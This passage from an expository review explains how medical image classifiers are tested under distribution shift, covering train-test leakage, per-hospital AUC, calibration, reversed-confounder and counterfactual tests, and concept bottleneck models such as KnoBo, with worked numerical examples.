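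One benchmark shows how much undetected copies of training images in a test set can distort a comparison. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six networks to sort brain MRI images into three kinds of tumour and no tumour. The images came from a popular public collection of 7,216, which a curator had assembled from three older datasets and split into training and testing folders. Asare computed a short fingerprint of every image, picked out pairs with similar fingerprints and compared their pixels. Of the 1,600 test images, 569 (36 per cent) had a near-duplicate in the training folder. Asare could trace 305 test images to individual patients, and 296 of those came from patients who also had images in the training folder.

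All six networks scored between 94.5 and 95.6 per cent on the full test set, and no two differed significantly after Asare corrected for the number of comparisons. They scored between 90.3 and 91.7 per cent on the 773 test images with no known duplicate or shared patient.

The planned external test set was BDNeuro-MRI, a separately published dataset of 5,941 images described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh. A check found that 4,266 of the images (72 per cent) were near-duplicates of images in the public collection, so using the full dataset would have meant testing the models mostly on copies.

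On the 1,675 remaining images, the six networks were no longer similarly accurate. Their accuracy ranged from 77.6 to 95.0 per cent, and 12 of the 15 pairwise differences were significant. The best, a large general-purpose network, ViT-L/16, was only 0.3 percentage points less accurate than on its internal test. MedSigLIP, a foundation model pretrained on medical images and text, had the highest validation accuracy (99.4 per cent) but the lowest external accuracy, 17.8 points below its internal test result. It labelled 22 per cent of the tumour images as tumour-free. When Asare combined the six networks using weights fitted to the validation data, MedSigLIP received 71 per cent of the weight and the combination scored 78.3 per cent, compared with 95.0 per cent for a plain average of the six.

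The six validation scores lay within about one point of each other, and Asare trained each network only once, so another run could have put a different network on top. The scores were no use for predicting a difference of 17 points elsewhere, but this doesn't mean that high validation scores predict poor generalisation. Most of BDNeuro-MRI turned out to be copied, so the origin of the remaining images is uncertain too.

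### Pooled scores and scores within each hospital

A model can score higher on a test set that mixes several hospitals than it does at any one of them, as Zech and colleagues found with pneumonia. This can happen because the AUC compares diseased images with healthy ones, including images from different hospitals. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images, with disease in 30 per cent of A's and 3 per cent of B's. Suppose also that a model recognises only the hospital, and gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one.

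There are 330 diseased images (300 from A and 30 from B) and 1,670 healthy ones (700 from A and 970 from B), which makes 330 × 1,670 = 551,100 pairs of one diseased and one healthy image. The AUC is the fraction of these pairs in which the diseased image has the higher score, with each tie counted as half.

| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Pairs | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
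| A | B | 300 × 970 = 291,000 | Correct | 291,000 |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | Tie | 105,000 |
| B | B | 30 × 970 = 29,100 | Tie | 14,550 |
| B | A | 30 × 700 = 21,000 | Wrong | 0 |

The points add up to 410,550 across 551,100 pairs, so the AUC for the two hospitals combined is about 0.745. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC there is exactly 0.5 and the model doesn't separate sick patients from healthy ones.

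Reporting the AUC separately for each hospital removes this illusion but makes each estimate less precise. With only 30 diseased images at hospital B, an AUC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. Separate AUCs also can't reveal shortcuts that work within a single hospital, such as recognising the emergency department's scanner.

### Holding out one site at a time

A team with images from several hospitals can train a classifier on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until every hospital has been the test site. This gives one external result per hospital, so the team can see how much the loss of accuracy varies instead of relying on a single test hospital that may be unusually easy or hard.

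*Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) describes the smallest version of the design, with dental X-rays from two clinics. The researchers train on one clinic's X-rays and test on the other's, then swap the clinics, with three training runs in each direction. Both clinics use identical equipment, so a gap in accuracy points to the patients or local practice, not the machine.

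They measure the gap as the internal F1 score minus the external F1 score. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that have the condition. Precision falls when a condition is rarer, even if the model classifies images with and without the condition just as well. A difference in prevalence alone can therefore produce a gap in F1 between two clinics.

Hospitals that pool their data often share protocols and labelling rules, so data from the hospital left out for testing may resemble the training data more than an outside hospital's would. The held-out scores are also no longer independent if the team changes the design after seeing them. Each round trains a new model, so the results describe the training method. The model that goes into use is usually trained on all the hospitals and has had no external test.

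### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can be high even when a classifier fails on one group of images, so researchers calculate accuracy separately for each group, by hospital, scanner, sex or age, and report the lowest figure. Asare's six networks all scored at least 98 per cent on test images from one of the older datasets in the public collection, but only 80 to 85 per cent on images from another, called SARTAJ. Accuracy varied far more between these datasets than between the networks, whose overall scores differed by about one percentage point.

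A low score for one group can result from wrong labels rather than model errors. The collection's curator has raised doubts about SARTAJ's labels, so some of the apparent errors may be correct answers.

Chance also lowers worst-group accuracy, because the lowest of several noisy numbers tends to be too low. Suppose a model is exactly 90 per cent accurate for everyone, and a team tests it on ten groups of 50 patients. The worst group will score about 83 per cent on average. Dividing the same patients into smaller groups will make the worst score look lower still, so the score means little without the size of the group. Worst-group accuracy can also be too high, because it covers only the groups that someone recorded, and the model may do worse on others.

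### Calibration and fixed thresholds

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 per cent of the images it gives an 80 per cent probability of disease are diseased. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

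MedSigLIP's calibration error rose from 0.039 on the internal test set to 0.205 on the external images, but its AUC on the external images, averaged over the four classes, was still 0.98. For each diagnosis, it usually ranked images with that diagnosis above images without it, but its probabilities for the four classes were out of balance, so the highest one was often wrong. Using some labelled local images to correct the balance might recover much of the lost accuracy.

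The corresponding test for a program that raises an alarm is to choose the threshold at the training site, keep it fixed, and report sensitivity and specificity at the new site. Only a fixed threshold shows how the program would perform on its first day at a new hospital. Choosing a new threshold using the new site's labels measures how well the model could perform after local adjustment, which is also useful to know.

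A model can be well calibrated without being able to distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. For example, if 10 per cent of patients are ill, a model that gives every patient a 10 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated. Poor calibration may be due only to a change in prevalence, which is easy to correct. A correction fitted at the training site can also make a model's probabilities worse on other data. Asare adjusted each network's confidence on validation images, where the networks were 98 to 99 per cent accurate. On the harder test images, the adjustment lowered the calibration error for most networks but left them too confident when they were wrong, and two other measures of the quality of their probabilities stayed the same or got slightly worse.

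### Reversing the confounder

Unlike the tests above, the reversed-confounder test is designed to isolate a particular shortcut. Researchers pick a confounder that the records contain, such as sex, and build a training set in which it is correlated with the diagnosis. For example, 90 per cent of the diseased patients are men and 90 per cent of the healthy ones are women. In the test set they reverse the correlation, so that 90 per cent of the diseased patients are women. The scanners and labelling rules stay the same, which rules out many other explanations for a drop in accuracy.

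A classifier that learned only to recognise sex would have an AUC of 0.90 on new images with the same mix as the training set, and 0.10 on images with the mix reversed. An AUC well below 0.5 is strong evidence of a shortcut, because if the images were merely unfamiliar, the model's predictions would be close to random and its AUC would be about 0.5.

Most classifiers combine real signs of disease with the shortcut, and their scores fall less far. Let a be the accuracy on images where the confounder matches the training pattern, d the accuracy where it doesn't, and p the share of test images that match. Then

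accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × d.

With a = 95 per cent and d = 60 per cent, the classifier scores 91.5 per cent when p is 0.9, as in training. It scores 77.5 per cent on a balanced test set, where p is 0.5, and 63.5 per cent when p is 0.1. The classifier is the same each time, so the size of the drop depends partly on the value of p the researchers chose. Two benchmarks with different values of p aren't comparable unless both report a and d.

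Some of the benchmark gains for concept-based models come from tests of this kind, which have several limits. The test covers only the confounder that the researchers thought of. A complete reversal is also rare in practice, where a link between sex and disease is more likely to weaken. If the confounder is a real risk factor, as age is for many diseases, a model scores worse on the test for using sound information. The classifier may also do badly on diseased women partly because the training set contained few of them.

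### Altering the scanner or sex in generated images

Sometimes a team has no labelled images from the new scanner and has to alter the ones it has. The older method changes every image's brightness, contrast or sharpness by a fixed amount. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative network to redraw each image as though another scanner had taken it or the patient's recorded sex were different. The network compresses the image into a set of hidden values. The team then changes the entry for scanner or sex, and the network rebuilds the image from the new entry and the same hidden values. This should leave most of the patient's anatomy unchanged.

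To test whether the redrawn images predict real losses, Stammel and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner. They measured how much performance changed on redrawn images and on real X-rays from another make, choosing real images with the same mix of ages and share of pneumonia. They did this in both directions with three network designs and three training runs each, which gave 18 pairs of predicted and real changes. They repeated the experiment for sex, for scanner and sex together, and with mammograms, where the task was to grade breast density.

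| What changed | Correlation with real change, redrawn images | Correlation, best simple edit | Direction of change predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The redrawn images gave clearly better estimates of the loss in performance than the simple edits, which mostly underestimated it. But the correlation of 0.93 for scanners is weak evidence that the test can predict which classifiers will handle a given scanner best. Performance fell on real images from Philips scanners and rose on those from the other make, and reproducing that difference, as the redrawn images did, is enough to produce a high correlation.

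Kendall's tau, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1, helps to separate the two abilities. For scanners it was 0.49. A test that always distinguished the harmful change of scanner from the harmless one, but ranked the nine classifiers in each direction at random, would have a tau of about 0.53. The scanner experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can make that distinction, but almost no evidence that it can pick the most robust classifier. The result for scanner and sex together is more encouraging, because tau was 0.83, compared with 0.77 by the same reasoning.

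On mammograms, the method predicted the direction of the change in AUC well but underestimated the size of the losses. For one scanner, the 2000D, its average error in predicting the change was 0.031, only slightly below the 0.033 to 0.040 for the simple edits.

The team had also trained the generative network on images from the target scanners, but without the diagnoses or any images of the test patients. A hospital could therefore use the method to predict failures on a new machine once it had plenty of unlabelled images from that machine, but not before it had any. Redrawing an image to change the patient's apparent sex may also change other things that go with sex in the data, such as how staff position the patient. The team tested only ordinary classifiers, not concept-based ones.

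### Dividing a drop among its causes

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital may come from differences in how the scanner makes images (acquisition), how people label them (annotation) or which kinds of patients come (case mix). Case mix can lower a score even if the model reads every kind of case as well as before. Suppose a model detects 95 per cent of obvious fractures and 60 per cent of subtle ones. Its sensitivity is 88 per cent at a hospital where 80 per cent of fractures are obvious, but 77.5 per cent at one where half are.

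If the records show which fractures are subtle, a team can compare accuracy on similar cases. If they don't, it can group patients by how closely they resemble those in the training data. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds data from familiar patients accurately and data from unfamiliar ones poorly, so the rebuilding error measures how unusual a patient is. If a model does well on the familiar patients and badly on the others, the cause is a new case mix. If it does badly on the familiar ones too, either the model is faulty or the link between the data and the outcome has changed.

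The team tested the method on a Dutch registry of heart-valve patients, predicting who would die after the procedure. In several comparisons, the model performed poorly on the external data overall, but for some groups of patients it did as well as in internal validation. In others, overall performance was acceptable, but the model failed seriously in one group. The registry holds tables of patient data, not images. With images, a new scanner would make every patient look unfamiliar, and the method would not distinguish differences in acquisition from differences in case mix unless the team measured resemblance on something other than pixels.

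When several things change at once, their separate effects may not add up to the total drop in accuracy. Suppose a model scores 90 at its training site, 84 with only a new scanner, 86 with only new annotators, and 78 with both. Changing the scanner lowers the score by 6 points if it happens first (90 to 84) and by 8 if it happens second (86 to 78). The scanner's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average effect over the possible orders, here 7 points. The annotators' Shapley value is the average of 4 and 6, or 5 points, and the two values add up to the full drop of 12.

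In practice, nobody can observe images from the new scanner labelled by the old annotators. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) estimate such missing combinations by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new site's. There may be hardly any such cases if a network can tell the two hospitals apart almost perfectly, and the method needs some to work.

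Researchers applied the method to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using data from 53 patients at four centres and seven annotators. They measured accuracy by how well the outlines overlapped. When the annotator changed, they attributed an average loss of 7.4 per cent to annotation and 1.6 per cent to acquisition. When the centre changed, they attributed 6.5 per cent to acquisition and 2.6 per cent to annotation. The expected cause accounted for the larger share both times, but each average was smaller than its standard deviation, which ranged from 5.8 to 9.1 points. No one has yet tested the method on a case where the true shares are known.

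Correctly attributing the loss of accuracy to a new scanner doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the scanner can also make real signs of disease look unfamiliar. Showing that a cue is available to the model doesn't prove that the model used it either. In the brain MRI collection, nearly all the tumour-free images came from one source, and simple classifiers built on the untuned features of three of the networks reached 84 to 89 per cent accuracy from the background alone, with the brain blanked out.

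The fully trained networks made little use of that background. They scored between 26 and 40 per cent with the brain blanked out (guessing gives 25), and lost at most 1.3 points with the background blanked out. This is evidence against a shortcut in the background, but it doesn't rule out one based on a source's typical contrast and sharpness, which also affect the brain itself.

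## The case that clinical concepts keep a classifier off false cues

An ordinary network computes its diagnosis from hundreds of unnamed numbers that it extracts from the image. Some of these numbers can record false cues, such as which hospital took the X-ray or how old the patient is. A concept bottleneck model computes its diagnosis only from scores for findings that appear in medical textbooks, such as fluid around the lung or an irregular border on a mole. No score stands for a hospital or an age, so supporters of these models argue that the step that predicts the diagnosis has no access to either. They add that the findings mean the same thing everywhere, so a rule that connects them to a diagnosis should still work at a new site.

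This argument holds only if the concept detector hasn't learned the false cue. Koh and colleagues expect the detector to learn less of the cue because the same concept occurs in many classes. Two later teams took their detectors from models trained on other images, in which nobody had tied the cue to the diagnosis.

### Birds on swapped backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, covering 200 species and labelled for 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. To control the false cue completely, they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from another collection. In training, each species had its own kind of scene, so all the robins might appear against the sky. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains.

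The standard network got the species wrong in 62.7 per cent of the test photographs. The bottleneck models got it wrong in 48.2 per cent with joint or independent training, and in 49.6 per cent with sequential training. The standard network had been the most accurate of the four on the original photographs, but it was the least accurate after the backgrounds were swapped.

This happens because species share attributes. Many species have black wings, so the training images show black wings against many backgrounds. A forest background may identify one species perfectly, but it is a poor predictor of black wings across species. Relying on the background therefore helps an attribute detector less than it helps a network that predicts the species directly.

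The background could still mislead the detectors. The team gave all birds of one species the same attribute labels, so a detector could in principle predict all 112 attributes from the scene. It would have to learn many scenes for each attribute, which is harder than learning one scene per species but not impossible. The detectors got about 7 per cent of attributes wrong on the shuffled backgrounds, compared with about 3 per cent on the original photographs. The background cue and the pasting may both have contributed to that increase.

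Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and claim only that a bottleneck can help when the false cue is more strongly correlated with the label than with the concepts. They see no reason to expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) supports that caution. It compares a standard network with a post-hoc bottleneck on the same bird images and a second collection, changing the images' geometry and content. The bottleneck did not make the classifier consistently more robust, and mostly changed which alterations affected it. This doesn't contradict the birds experiment, because altering test images is different from planting a false cue in the training set, but it shows how much a bottleneck's benefit depends on the kind of shift.

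Koh and colleagues' condition offers less protection in medicine, where a classifier often has only two classes to separate. Suppose all the diseased patients in a training set come from hospital A and all the healthy ones from hospital B, in equal numbers. A finding occurs in 80 per cent of the diseased patients and 10 per cent of the healthy ones. A network that recognises only the hospital will get the diagnosis right every time and the finding right 85 per cent of the time. The hospital is a weaker cue for the finding than for the diagnosis, but it is still strong enough that a detector trained on these images could easily learn to use it. This is a reason to train the detector on different images.

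### Findings proposed by GPT-4

In *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a bottleneck for chest X-rays without annotated findings. They asked GPT-4 which visual attributes help recognise each disease. For effusion, or fluid around the lung, its suggestions included blunting of the costophrenic angles, the normally sharp corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs. They also used GPT-4 to shorten the descriptions, remove duplicates and pick the most distinctive findings.

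To score the findings, the team used BioViL, a vision-language model for medical images. BioViL turns the description of a finding into a vector t, and each small region of the X-ray into a vector v. The score for the finding is the average, over all regions, of the cosine similarity

(t · v) / (|t| |v|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The team rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and trained a linear layer to make the diagnosis from them. Only this last layer learned from the new training set. A false cue there could change the weight of each finding, but not the way BioViL scored it.

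Yan and colleagues then built four datasets with a strong confounder:

- In NIH-gender, the training set contained men with atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and women with effusion. The test set contained women with atelectasis and men with effusion.
- In NIH-age, the normal training X-rays came from patients aged 16 or under and the abnormal ones from patients aged 70 or over. The test set reversed this.
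- NIH-agemix was similar, but 10 per cent of each training class came from the other age group.
- In Covid-mix, the task was to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The COVID-19 images came from public collections, and the other pneumonia images came from one medical system in training and a different one in testing.

The table gives accuracy on the test sets in per cent. The first row is an ordinary network trained to predict the diagnosis directly from the image. The second is a linear layer on BioViL's image features, without concepts.

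| Model | NIH-gender | NIH-age | NIH-agemix | Covid-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 21.7 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| BioViL image features | 71.6 | 9.4 | 13.7 | 51.1 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with a side path | 77.4 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4 concepts | 79.6 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 62.4 |

The largest gain was on NIH-age, where accuracy rose from 9.4 per cent with the classifier on image features to 50.7 per cent with the concept-based model. The classifier on image features had learned to tell young patients from old ones almost perfectly, so it was wrong about nearly everyone once the link between age and diagnosis reversed. The concept-based model made that mistake less consistently, but chance is 50 per cent on a two-class test, so it was no better than chance at telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones.

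Two rows of the table fit the supporters' argument especially well. The post-hoc bottleneck, whose side path bypasses the concepts, did little better than the image features alone on either age test, as one would expect if the age cue reached the diagnosis through that path. But the two bottlenecks also computed their concept scores differently, so the side path may not be the only cause.

On NIH-gender, the concepts contributed much less. Moving from the ordinary network to image features from BioViL, a frozen medical model, raised accuracy by 49.9 points, and adding the concepts raised it by another 8. A hospital could therefore have had most of the improvement without using concepts.

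The Covid-mix result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The training images of other pneumonia showed children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou, while the test images came from the NIH collection, which is mostly of adults. A classifier that had only learned to tell children from adults would label almost every test image as COVID-19 and be right about half the time. Every other method the team tried scored between 47 and 53 per cent. The concept-based model did clearly better, at 62.4 per cent, but was still wrong about more than a third of the patients.

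Yan and colleagues report an average improvement of 19 per cent over image features. This means 19 percentage points, and it matches the average gain when the concept model is compared with the better of two versions of the image-feature classifier on each dataset. The average gain over the version in the table is 25 points. On four ordinary X-ray collections without a planted confounder, using concepts reduced performance little or not at all. The concept model was within half a point of the image features on two of them and about 1.8 points ahead on the other two.

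### How KnoBo turns medical papers into a classifier

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) make the most developed version of the case in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied fairness across hospitals.) Their model, KnoBo (short for "knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), takes its list of findings from medical writing before it learns from any diagnosed images. In their conference slides, they compare the model to medical education, in which students learn first from textbooks and then from patients during residency.

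They argue that neural networks need this help because they lack a suitable prior for medical images. A prior is the bias a model has before training. To measure it, they fitted one linear classifier to the output of untrained networks with random weights, and another directly to 768 pixels. On five collections of everyday photographs, the untrained transformer ViT-L/14 averaged 30.7 per cent accuracy, against 16.0 per cent for the pixels. On five collections of X-rays it averaged 50.6 per cent, against 53.2 per cent for the pixels, and on skin images the two were nearly equal, at 61.5 and 61.6 per cent.

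This is weak evidence for the medical conclusion. The tie on skin images depends on a collection with only 20 test images, and without that collection the untrained network leads 63.0 to 59.5 per cent. Developers also rarely start from an untrained network. Yang and colleagues later compare KnoBo with a transformer that they had pretrained on many medical images, and that pretraining would have changed whatever prior the transformer started with.

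They describe the model as a sum of three terms:

log P(y, C, θ | I) = log P(C) + log P(θ) + log P(y | I, C, θ),

where I is the image, y the diagnosis, C the set of concepts and θ the weights of the label head. The first term favours concepts that appear in medical documents, the second favours weights that agree with medical knowledge, and the third measures how well the model fits the diagnosed images. Optimising all of it at once is impractical, so they choose the concepts first, then train the detectors, and fit the label head last.

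To choose the concepts, the team downloaded 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and cut them into 156.9 million short passages. A search program retrieved the ten passages that best matched the name of each diagnosis. GPT-4 then turned these passages into yes-or-no questions about the image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?". Each new question was used as a search query to find more passages and generate more questions, until there were about 200 questions.

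GPT-4 also checked that each question differed from the others, that a person could answer it from the image, and that the pretraining collection held enough examples of both answers. The team kept the 150 questions that their detectors could answer most accurately. Every question comes with the passage it was based on, so a doctor can check its source. Two medical students rated a sample of 30 questions from each list on a scale from 1 to 4. They gave the X-ray questions 3.70 for relevance to diagnosis but only 2.77 for how well one could verify them in the image.

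The instructions to GPT-4 forbade questions that contained the name of the disease, but a question could still use a synonym. One of the X-ray questions is "Is there lung collapse?", which is essentially a plain-English name for atelectasis. Three of the five X-ray tests below require the model to tell atelectasis from effusion. In those tests, KnoBo may already have had a detector for one of the two diagnoses, trained on separate images, which would help it whether or not the other 149 findings were useful.

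**Training the detectors.** For X-rays, the team used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 images with radiologists' reports. For each question they picked the 1,000 reports whose wording was most similar to it and another 1,000 at random. A language model, Flan-T5-XXL, read each report and answered yes or no, and these answers became the training labels. The detector for a concept c is a logistic regression,

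g_c(x) = σ(x · W_c),

where x is the list of features that a pretrained network computes from the image, W_c is a list of weights and σ is the logistic function.

No comparable collection of reports exists for skin images, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to describe 56,590 of them. The skin detectors therefore learned from one model's descriptions, without a dermatologist's reading. Yang and colleagues consider this a likely reason for KnoBo's weaker results on ordinary skin collections. None of the images GPT-4V described appeared in the tests.

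**Fitting the label head.** The label head is linear, and a language model decides in advance which sign each weight should have. It records +1 if a finding should count towards a diagnosis and −1 if it should count against it. The training procedure then adds a penalty for departing from these signs:

L_prior = (1 / (N × N_C)) × Σ |tanh(w) − w_prior|,

where N is the number of diagnoses, N_C the number of concepts, and the sum runs over all the weights. The function tanh squeezes each weight w into the range from −1 to 1, so that it can be compared with its preferred sign, w_prior. The total loss is the usual cross-entropy plus this penalty.

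If the preferred sign is +1, a weight of 2 has a tanh of 0.96 and adds 0.04 to the sum, a weight of 0 adds 1, and a weight of −2 adds 1.96. If the healthy patients in a training set come from a hospital whose machine makes lungs look hazy, ordinary training might treat haziness as evidence of health. The penalty pushes the weight on haziness back towards the sign a doctor would expect.

The penalty is weak because, with two diagnoses and 150 concepts, the sum is divided by 300. Moving one weight from −2 to 2 lowers the loss by only about 0.006, and a strong pattern in the data can outweigh that. The penalty also has no neutral setting, so it pushes even an irrelevant finding to count for or against each diagnosis. But it requires no work from doctors. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that an earlier method of aligning a bottleneck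 with clinical knowledge, by Pang and colleagues, needed additional labels to mark the preferred concepts.

### KnoBo against a fine-tuned transformer

Yang and colleagues built ten two-class datasets, five of X-rays and five of skin lesions, each with one confounder. In training, all images of one class came from one patient group and all images of the other class came from the other group. In the test set, this pairing was completely reversed. Their main black-box comparison was ViT-L/14, which they pretrained on the same medical images and then fine-tuned on each confounded training set. Fine-tuning adjusted all of ViT-L/14's weights, while KnoBo fitted only its label head to the confounded images.

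The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Confounder | Transformer, in-domain | KnoBo, in-domain | Transformer, reversed | KnoBo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: sex | 97.0 | 88.6 | 30.9 | 78.6 |
| X-ray: age | 97.4 | 88.8 | 3.2 | 38.8 |
| X-ray: patient position | 99.7 | 95.7 | 2.7 | 45.3 |
| X-ray: race | 89.4 | 84.0 | 48.2 | 79.0 |
| X-ray: hospital source | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.1 | 52.3 |
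| **X-ray average** | 96.7 | 89.7 | 17.0 | 58.8 |
| Skin: sex | 92.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 | 79.7 |
| Skin: age | 95.0 | 88.0 | 61.3 | 67.7 |
| Skin: body site | 94.8 | 80.7 | 38.3 | 58.8 |
| Skin: skin colour | 96.9 | 89.2 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| Skin: hospital | 99.2 | 88.2 | 10.0 | 77.5 |
| **Skin average** | 95.6 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 70.5 |

KnoBo was more accurate than the transformer on all ten reversed test sets, by an average of 41.8 percentage points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. The "32.4 %" in the paper's abstract is the mean of these two differences, in percentage points. KnoBo was right about 3.5 times as often as the transformer on the X-rays and 1.5 times as often on the skin lesions.

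The clearest success is the skin test in which benign and malignant lesions came from different hospitals, one in Barcelona and the other in Vienna. When the pairing of hospital and diagnosis was reversed, the transformer's accuracy fell from 99.2 to 10.0 per cent, which means it had learned to recognise little except the hospital. KnoBo's accuracy fell from 88.2 to 77.5 per cent.

On the corresponding X-ray test, however, KnoBo's result can't be told apart from guessing. One diagnosis came from the NIH collection and the other from CheXpert, the Stanford collection. The transformer classified only one of the 1,000 reversed images correctly, while KnoBo scored 52.3 per cent. The test sets are balanced, so guessing scores 50 per cent, and with 1,000 images the margin of error is about 3 points either way. KnoBo's 45.3 per cent for patient position, on 300 images, can't be told apart from guessing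 either.

KnoBo's 38.8 per cent for age is well below 50, even allowing for a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 150 scores must still carry information about the patient's age, and the label head must have used it. The bottleneck reduced the age cue but didn't remove it, so it isn't literally true that a concept-based model has no place to store a false cue. No hospital could use a classifier that performed like this, even though it is 35.6 points better than the transformer.

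Yang and colleagues reply that they deliberately made the test adversarial, so the scores on the reversed images don't predict accuracy in a clinic. They also note that doctors don't fail in these ways, and recommend using such models together with medical experts.

A fairer estimate for ordinary use comes from assuming that the confounder is unrelated to the diagnosis at the new site, so that half the patients match the training pattern. The expected accuracy is then the mean of the in-domain and reversed scores. On X-rays, this is 74.3 per cent for KnoBo and 56.8 per cent for the transformer. On skin lesions, it is 78.3 and 71.6 per cent. KnoBo therefore leads by 17.5 points on X-rays and 6.7 on skin lesions, compared with 41.8 and 22.9 on the reversed scores alone.

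The same calculation shows when the transformer would be the better choice. If a share p of patients match the training pattern, the two models have equal accuracy on X-rays when

96.7p + 17.0(1 − p) = 89.7p + 58.8(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.86. For skin lesions the value is 0.70. KnoBo is more accurate at a site where fewer patients than this match the pattern, and the transformer is more accurate where more of them do. This assumes that the accuracy within each group stays the same. It also describes models whose training sets had no exceptions to the false pattern at all, and a transformer that had seen some exceptions would probably have learned more about the disease.

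In-domain error rates roughly tripled, from 3.3 to 10.3 per cent on X-rays and from 4.4 to 14.0 per cent on skin lesions, a loss of accuracy that Yang and colleagues describe as a small sacrifice. But the confounder predicted the diagnosis perfectly in the in-domain images, so any model that stopped relying on it would have lost accuracy on them. The in-domain scores may be slightly too high for both models, because they come from the validation images that the team also used to pick the best version of each.

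### Rules and tools in place of soft scores

Several later designs change the bottleneck, though their developers don't always test them on data from other sources. *NeRD* (2026) explains each skin diagnosis with about six findings, whereas earlier bottlenecks scored all 28 or 32 on the list. It evaluates its models on held-out images from the collections they were trained on. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) presents UniCon, which recognises findings with an AUC of 0.910 on one skin collection, compared with 0.861 for a standard bottleneck. The paper presents this as assurance that the diagnosis rests on genuine evidence rather than spurious correlations.

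That conclusion doesn't follow from the AUC because a concept detector that relies on a false cue can also score well on validation images containing that cue, as Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested their model on a different source in *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification*. They wanted to reduce concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something else. For example, a score of 0.71 instead of 0.62 for "ulcer" might reflect the camera. To limit this, their Concept Rule Learner rounds every score to 0 or 1, then learns rules that combine findings with AND and OR. Each rule that applies adds its weight to the total for a diagnosis.

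Rules of this kind are hard to train because a yes-or-no connection can't change gradually. During training, the team instead gives each connection a weight w that can take any value between 0 and 1, and replaces AND with a product of terms 1 − w(1 − n), where n is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. If w is 1, the term equals n, so one missing finding makes the whole product zero. If w is 0, the term is always 1 and the rule ignores the finding. The finished model linked ulcers, crusts and visible small blood vessels to malignancy, which agrees with medical knowledge.

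The team trained the model on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, using 48 findings annotated by dermatologists, and tested it on another collection, Diverse Dermatology Images. Its accuracy fell from 75.95 to 73.46 per cent. Six other concept-based models scored between 73.5 and 76.5 per cent on the first collection but only 62.2 to 64.3 per cent on the second. One of the six also rounded its scores to 0 or 1 but had no rules, and it reached only 63.8 per cent on the second collection, so rounding alone doesn't explain the model's smaller drop.

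The rule-based model's advantage is probably smaller than its accuracy suggests. About three quarters of the lesions in the second collection are benign, so a program that called every lesion benign would be about 74 per cent accurate. The model's lead is smaller on the F1 score, which accounts for missed cancers and false alarms. It scored 63.4 per cent, against 59.7 for the best of the others, and its F1 fell by 12.5 points between the two collections. Gao and colleagues compared it only with other concept-based models, so their experiment is some evidence that rules make a bottleneck more robust, but it can't show whether a black-box model would have done worse.

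A tool-based bottleneck lets more information through. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding* that one number per finding discards its location, which often matters in medicine. They replace the concept scores with maps that specialised programs produce from the image. For tissue slides, one program finds the nucleus of every cell, and its output becomes five maps showing features such as the nuclei's outlines, centres and types. A medical vision-language model, MedGemma, picks the three most relevant maps for each image. A small network then makes the diagnosis from those maps and never receives the original image. Training does not change the mapping programs.

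The team tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from five Dutch hospitals, in which the task is to recognise small patches that contain breast cancer. Three hospitals supply the training images. The other two supply images for testing under shift, and one of them was chosen for its distinctive stain. The tool-based model scored 92.3 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for EfficientNet, a standard network that works directly from the image. Without pretraining on everyday photographs, the scores fell to 86.7 and 72.6 per cent respectively.

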